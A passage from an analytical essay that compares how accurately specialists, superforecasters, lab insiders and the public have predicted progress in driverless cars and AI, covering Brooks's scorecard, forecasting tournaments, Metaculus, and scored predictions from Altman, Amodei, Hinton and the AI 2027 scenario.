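| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area of one major city | 2032 | something close to it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
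| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | no city has done so |

Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly. In 2019, when Musk was promising a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, Brooks predicted there would be none. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared 18 months early that he had correctly predicted driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not see it reaching 50 a year later. Waymo passed ten sooner than he expected, but it would still have to more than triple its number of cities during 2027 to prove him wrong.

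Brooks's clearest error was predicting that San Francisco would have no driverless taxi service without fixed stops before 2032. Something very close to one existed there in 2024. He also got the order wrong. He thought that driverless taxis would first use marked stops and special lanes, spread to ten cities in that form, and only later pick people up wherever they liked. Waymo instead learned to handle ordinary streets in a few cities before it expanded. Cities have barely started to make the changes Brooks expected.

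### Brooks as his own judge

Brooks does not accept that he was wrong about San Francisco. He originally graded his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. When he reviewed this one in January 2025, he added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. He gave it to Waymo because people still help the cars.

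In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread started by calvinfo, one commenter accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo reported only one disengagement about every 10,000 miles. But a disengagement is when a car being tested stops driving itself or a safety driver takes over, so the figure doesn't measure how often the taxi service needs remote help. Brooks had written that such help was believed to be needed every few miles. The California figures imply that cars stop for remote assistance about every 200 miles. That is roughly fifty times less often than Brooks's estimate and fifty times more often than the commenter's figure suggests, though the California figures may leave out help that cars receive without stopping.

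Brooks also suspected in 2021 that Waymo might need one remote worker for every car. In California there were about 73 assistance stops an hour on average in the third quarter of 2026. If each took a worker five minutes, about six people could have handled the average load, far fewer than one per car. Busy periods would need more.

Brooks's strongest defence is that his original post said the milestones were about sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year at the start of 2026, but this doesn't show that it made a profit, and Karpathy thought in October 2025 that the service was still uneconomical. If the business has to be sustainable, the San Francisco milestone may not have been reached. Brooks has relied much more on the argument about human helpers, which he has not applied consistently. In July 2026 he agreed to count services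 with remote help towards the 50-city prediction, which he expected to win anyway, but he did not reopen the San Francisco prediction, which he would probably lose under the same rule.

One date has also changed. The 2018 post and the 2021 scorecard give 2022 as the earliest year for the first restricted taxi service, but both of his 2026 tables give 2021, although he writes in January that he has never altered the text of his predictions. This may be a copying mistake, and it doesn't affect the result. With either date, he was too pessimistic if the Phoenix suburb counts as a major city and right if only San Francisco does.

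A bigger problem is that all 15 dated predictions in Brooks's self-driving table, which also covers electric and flying cars, give an earliest year, but only one also gives a latest year. A technology's late arrival can't prove an earliest year wrong, just as it couldn't disprove the statement that fusion was at least 25 years away. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* reports that he had 14 accurate predictions by January 2023, including ones about things that hadn't happened yet. He also counts as correct his prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and Brooks admits that his date was probably "wildly optimistic". His scorecard therefore shows that he avoided dates that were too early, but it provides little evidence of whether he could have named the right ones.

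Brooks is better described as a specialist in a neighbouring field than as an insider to self-driving cars, so his record doesn't show that insiders can be cautious about their own technology. He has worked in AI and robotics for fifty years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He has much of the relevant knowledge, but he has not run a driverless car programme and has no driverless car of his own to make promises about.

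Much of his reasoning was also the kind a generalist would use. In 2018 he compared driverless cars with other technologies that had worked long before people adopted them. One was IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers had defined in 1996. By his rules of thumb it should have been universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried no more than about a fifth of most kinds of traffic. He concluded that anything existing only as a prototype was a long way off. This was good guidance for predicting when a driverless service would operate in fifty cities, but it made his prediction for San Francisco eight years too cautious.

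## Specialists and generalists compared on the same questions

Brooks often reasoned as a generalist would, but nobody gave his list of predictions to the people building driverless cars, so we can't tell from his scorecard which kind of forecaster does better. The most direct test is to ask specialists and generalists the same questions and score their answers by the same rule, so that neither group can look better by choosing easier questions or grading its own answers. Researchers have made several such comparisons on AI since 2021, and both groups have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

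### Scoring a probability

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

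Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a person who believes that an event is 80% likely does best by saying 80%. The Brier score penalizes a probability that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low, so researchers have to check separately whether someone expects technology too early or too late.

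### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed radically about where the Cold War was heading. He collected checkable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of experts, waited to see which came true, and published the results in a 2005 book. Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* repeats the famous comparison that came from those results, that the experts were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Grace and colleagues instead describe the finding as showing that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations.

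If the experts did no better than random guessing, their forecasts carried no information. Forecasts less accurate than an extrapolation of past trends could still have been useful, even though a better method existed. Neither comparison shows whether the experts expected change too early.

Grace and colleagues also give a reason the finding may not apply to technology. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress has been very regular in computer hardware, genomics, solar energy and some measures of AI performance. AI specialists could use these trends in their forecasts, while Cold War analysts had much less to extrapolate from. But outsiders can extrapolate published trends too, so this regularity is a better reason to expect accurate technology forecasts than to expect specialists to forecast better than outsiders.

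Tetlock then looked for people who forecast well, and a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015 showed that some people, called superforecasters, consistently do. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they made up only about 1.5% of a group of interested volunteers, and that tournament questions have to be much more clear-cut than most real problems. Their advantage also amounts to only months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

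### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with specialists on many of the same questions. Its experts typically worked on the relevant risks in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and participants debated and revised their forecasts again. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

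By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and generalists performed equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. It also reports that educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

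Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many questions asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited these rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

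Specialists and generalists tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress AI systems actually made.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
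| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A well-calibrated forecaster is surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress, so the average in the last row should be near 50% over many questions. Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. However, four results are a small sample, and they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

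Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

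The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, as Tichy's Delphi results would suggest. Their optimism made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so knowing only that specialists are relatively optimistic would not have been enough to tell which group to trust on either subject.

### Benchmarks and other signs of progress

In a smaller comparison that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, specialists and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Perhaps the researchers better understood what the first year's surprise implied, though one year's improvement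 can't establish that.

The forecasting website Metaculus provides an older record, mostly from before ChatGPT. Anyone can forecast there, and the site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been right before. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes and 111 questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

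Prieto found no bias across all the questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The site's forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that difference could be chance. This could mean that AI does better on tests than forecasters expect but affects the world less. He doubted that his data could support this conclusion, because the computing questions were largely about supercomputers that rarely train AI, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines.

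The forecasts were not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and zero is what a forecast would get by spreading its probability evenly over the range of possible answers. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Forecasts that looked about two years ahead were no worse than those for less than a year. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the true value more often below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

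Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a similar weakness on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by a smaller margin on its 56 AI questions than on all 1,373 questions in the sample. AI may be unusually hard to predict, but the site may also have chosen harder questions about AI or attracted forecasters who knew less about the field.

Alexander also graded forecasts of 32 AI milestones from the researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022. The 2016 forecasts looked unbiased, with six too early and six too late. For the 2022 forecasts, nine milestones came sooner than researchers expected and none came later. But the earliest date in those forecasts was 2024, and Alexander graded them before then, so no milestone could yet have been late. This problem, the reverse of the one with AGI dates, makes the 2022 result weaker evidence of underprediction than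 it appears.

Researchers in the 2022 survey had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did, and some had already been reached when the researchers answered. ChatGPT reached five milestones within three months of the survey, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This counts against the claim that specialists' dates are informative. The correlation might improve as more milestones are reached, because few had a known date when Alexander calculated it.

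### The expert panel since 2025

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. The institute wrote that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

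The evidence from this one test is weaker than the percentages make it seem. A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard section contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median expert had in effect predicted two. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. But later results may have widened the gap. Todd, a panel member, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

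In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
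| Year AI completes 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the other two groups' forecasts. The superforecasters also expected 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts, so generalists don't always predict slower AI progress.

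The experts' two medians imply a sudden slowdown. Task length would double about every seven months as it rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, then about every two and a half to three years as it rises to 8 hours in 2030. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026. The experts' two medians may have come from different people, so no individual need expect this slowdown. Still, the median expert forecast for 2026 came close to failing within weeks, and the one for 2030 implies much slower progress.

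The institute does not seem to have published an overall score for the panel. Todd scored some of its forecasts informally on October 24, 2026. The clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He had expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some measures outside the laboratory also rose faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. In the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, only benchmark scores clearly exceeded the forecasts. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have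 had large effects on employment or GDP.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he scored the questions he had answered himself and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he counts himself among those who expected slower progress than occurred, and both misses he reports in his own formal forecasts were in that direction.

### From benchmarks to a distant breakthrough

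A forecaster who underestimated AI's score on a mathematics test has not necessarily predicted AGI too late. Suppose two people predict AGI in 2060. The first extended a trend in test scores, and should choose an earlier date if AI passes the tests years ahead of that trend. The second expects AI to pass the tests soon but thinks that making it reliable enough to do a whole job will take decades. That argument might be right, and rapid progress on tests barely affects it.

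Many superforecasters gave late dates because earlier AI predictions had failed. The benchmark results count against assuming that the specialists closest to AI are always too optimistic about it, though they don't refute the superforecasters' reasoning. On the questions in the tournament's table, superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved towards the experts' forecasts.

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that the more accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates. This is only modest evidence that the two are unrelated. With 38 questions, luck accounts for some of the differences in accuracy, which would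 make any real correlation look weaker. The comparison also concerned risks rather than dates for AGI.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would count heavily against the superforecasters, since the experts thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, both groups would have excellent Brier scores, 0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts. That result would be little evidence that the superforecasters are right about 2060, because they thought it only about 1.09 times as likely as the experts did (99% against 91%).

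Most of the specialists in these comparisons were also not insiders at the laboratories that made predictions. Many of the tournament's experts worked at universities or think tanks. The panel includes some industry leaders, but its published medians combine their answers with those of economists and policy researchers. The surveys Alexander graded went to people who had published at leading conferences, regardless of employer.

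University researchers usually learn what a new model can do when the company releases it, while the company's employees may have used it for months. That should help the employees predict next year's benchmark scores, though it may not help them predict the date of an event decades away. They may also own shares in the company. We can't tell from these comparisons how much either difference matters, because none of them scored company employees separately.

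## Dated predictions by people at AI laboratories

Founders, executives and researchers at AI laboratories have made many public predictions since 2015. Of those whose dates have passed, some were much too early, some came true, and a few were too cautious. We can't calculate a success rate from them, because nobody has a complete list or knows how many are missing.

### What the existing lists leave out

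Several websites score AI predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scoreboard, had judged five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026 and counted one as correct. It collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be bold and so may not be representative. Even if the five were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 72%.

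The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so correct ones never count in the forecasters' favour. It also includes a 1970 forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years, which was attributed to Marvin Minsky but which he denied making. A third site, the AI Prophecy Index, labels its verdicts as AI-assisted and advises readers to check the linked sources. Such sites can help a researcher find predictions, but their verdicts are weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters were.

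Lists of dated predictions rarely include cautious insiders. Early in 2025, amid talk of coming "super-agents", the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that many research problems remained unsolved, according to Futurism's *Axios of Evil*. He gave no date, so nobody can score his statement. Other insiders cannot speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to a successful AI forecast, but OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say publicly, and the sequel came out only after he left, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast.

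### Predictions that critics quote

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2021 some programs could match radiologists on narrow tasks, but none could do the whole job, and hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of scans, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His expertise was in AI rather than medicine, and even a program that read every scan better than a person would have left radiologists with procedures to perform and doctors to advise.

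Elon Musk, who founded the laboratory xAI in 2023, predicted in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The forum review *2025 in ai predictions* judged this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. Musk did not specify a test, and a model can recall more chemistry than any chemist and still fail at work that a trainee could do. His predictions about driverless cars have been similarly premature.

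The same review scored two bold predictions that were much more precise. Aidan McLau, who joined OpenAI around that time, gave a 60% chance that one of its models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Victor Taelin, who runs a small AI company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that the company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review scored this prediction as false too.

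Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known prediction about programming. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. Nobody measures the share for all the world's code, but it was almost certainly far below 90%. That October, Amodei claimed that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had not originally limited the prediction to those companies, and outsiders couldn't check his claim. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does, because even when a model writes all the code, a person may still decide what to build and find the mistakes.

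Sam Altman's prediction for 2025 is harder to judge. He wrote that January that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. By June he was writing that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived. The claim is plausible for programming, since Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September, but general-purpose agents that book trips or order food struggled to attract users. Evidence that agents changed companies' output in 2025 is much weaker. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

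Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted in the same month as Altman that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Heads of laboratories rarely admit this while still selling the technology, so his statement is good evidence that he had expected progress too soon.

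### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). The Information called this a "very specific prediction", but Altman presented the dates as internal goals that the company might fail to meet. A company can direct people and money towards its own goal, so whether it succeeds depends partly on how well it is managed.

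OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached the first target, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself.

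The definition gives no success rate, which leaves a lot of room. A system that completes one such task in ten "can" carry them out, in a sense. OpenAI published an update in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks successfully:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
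|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks that take a person a few days are several times longer than any in the table. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed about three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a trained model.

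The September post had reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but it does show how broad the term "intern" is. OpenAI also reported that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, which measures effort rather than results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this figure shows how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

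An internal poll that Infobae describes may be the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers were judging their employer's product, but they also had to use it.

OpenAI met the deadline by its own definition, but nobody independent has confirmed it. Outsiders have so far reanalysed the company's figures rather than tested the system. In November the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the equivalent was about nine minutes. An employer who wanted an intern to be right four times in five would say that OpenAI had missed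 its target, though one willing to supervise closely and discard the failures might say it had succeeded.

### Predictions that came true or were too cautious

Correct predictions attract less attention, partly because they sound obvious afterwards. In March 2021 Altman wrote that within five years computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Well before March 2026, chatbots were doing both. In the same essay he expected programs to make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after 2031, which by his own later account was too late. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he told an Amazon conference that the next generation of models would help people discover science, and that the pace of change since ChatGPT had been "astonishing".

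Altman was also mostly right about programming contests. In February 2025 he said that an internal model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming and might reach first place by the end of the year. That September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team. He had been talking about a different ranking, so the result matches his prediction closely but not exactly.

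In June 2025 he predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". Judging by OpenAI employees' accounts, this seems to have come true in a modest sense. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited the company's coding assistant, Codex, with key insights, and another said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

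Paul Christiano, who led a safety team at OpenAI until early 2021, greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a public disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, he put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Christiano's estimate was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament, so he was no more optimistic than other specialists despite having worked at a leading laboratory.

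Two other cautious forecasters joined OpenAI only after making their forecasts, which therefore count as outsiders' predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following five years but lists some errors. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not occur. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how he abandoned his scepticism during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence, and then accepted a position at OpenAI. Both men's careers fit the idea that people go to work at AI laboratories after becoming convinced that the technology will succeed.

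### Matthews's case for listening

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the former journalist Dylan Matthews (2026) argues that people close to AI have earned more trust. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to choose how to do good. He was alarmed to find many of them worrying about AI, and wrote an article for Vox calling this concern a distraction from poverty and animal welfare. He now considers the article plainly wrong. Three people he met at the conference went on to help found Anthropic, to shape the personality of its model Claude, and to start a leading AI safety organisation.

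Matthews traces his mistake to two habits. He assumed that if AI were about to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted any argument that depended on extrapolating far into the future. Both habits seemed sensible, and generalists still rely on them to discount predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Matthews concludes that institutions are worse at predicting than he had thought, or have less reason to try.

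Matthews's evidence includes some forecasts that can be scored. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, spending was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion, 25% to 35% more than Aschenbrenner projected. Matthews also praises the forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. Their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue.

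Matthews's argument is a good reason not to dismiss such people as cranks, but it supports the laboratories' dates only indirectly. Cotra and Wildeford are forecasters and policy researchers, not laboratory staff. The people Matthews met in 2015 were right that AI could become hugely important, but that is a less specific prediction than a date. He also remembers the ones who became successful, whereas a fair count would include everyone who made surprising technological predictions. He does acknowledge one group that did badly, the Extropians, futurists whose mailing lists date from the 1990s. Matthews works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. He doesn't ask readers to accept every forecast, and he remains very sceptical that AI will produce economic growth of 30% a year.

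### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed set of scoreable predictions comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading laboratory early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo had previously worked at an AI laboratory, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a superforecaster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario and estimated that the measures in it advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario had valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace over that period.

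The team then combined 15 such predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. To stop these from dominating the result, the team averaged the scores within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To see why the methods differ, suppose the seven computing predictions all score 100% and the other eight, split evenly among four categories, all score 50%. Averaging all 15 scores gives 73%, while averaging the five category averages gives 60%.

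The pace can be turned into dates. The scenario's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 it revised its estimate of the pace upwards.

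The forecasters were less far off than a score of 65% suggests, because their scenario was one possible course of events, and a faster one than some of them thought most likely. The announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The scenario overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but by the team's count the best model managed 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. OpenAI reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

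An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the SWE-bench prediction more favorably, calling it remarkably close. It used higher published scores, including 82% for a model released at the end of September. By that score, the scenario missed by only three points, while a forecast of no progress would have missed by ten. The prediction was therefore either one of the scenario's worst or one of its better ones, depending on which score is counted.

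Another result is harder to interpret because the team made an error in the graph it published with the scenario. METR's measure of the longest programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time advanced at 104% of the pace of a central forecast from the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in that graph.

The scenario did badly on uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research), scoring 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team attributed this mostly to a revised estimate of the starting level. AI Futures Project explains that the team wrote the scenario before METR's trial appeared, and so overestimated uplift in early 2025. By late 2025, uplift had reached about the level the team had originally assumed for early 2025.

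The scenario has uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026, and that forecast looks more accurate than it once did. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with AI assistance probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If "most" means more than half, AI assistance alone made progress between about 1.45 and 1.9 times as fast. However, the index doesn't directly measure uplift, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

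Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of the real work tasks AI can complete inside a laboratory by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even allowing for that, the scenario's estimate would still be at least ten times too high.

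### Capabilities, use and jobs

Critics often suggest that insiders predict AI capabilities fairly well but expect adoption and changes to jobs too soon. Hanania makes a version of this argument in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks those who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. The table sorts predictions made by people who have worked at AI companies, along with the revenue forecast from *AI 2027*.

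| Result | What models can do | How much people use or spend on AI | Jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | Hinton on scans, Musk, McLau, Taelin, Zuckerberg on engineers | Amodei on code | Hinton on training radiologists |
| Right or nearly right | Altman on law and medicine, contests and insights; OpenAI's intern, by its own account | *AI 2027* on OpenAI's revenue | none |
| Too cautious | Christiano on the olympiad | Aschenbrenner on investment | none |
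| Disputed or not yet due | none | Altman on agents at work | Altman on companies' output, Amodei on entry-level jobs |

The critics' version does not hold in the first column, which contains the most predictions that were too early. Those were mostly sweeping claims, such as that AI would surpass every human or replace an engineer, while the correct predictions usually concerned a particular kind of task. The middle column is mixed, since Amodei expected programmers to hand over their work sooner than they did, but forecasts of how much money would go into AI were too low.

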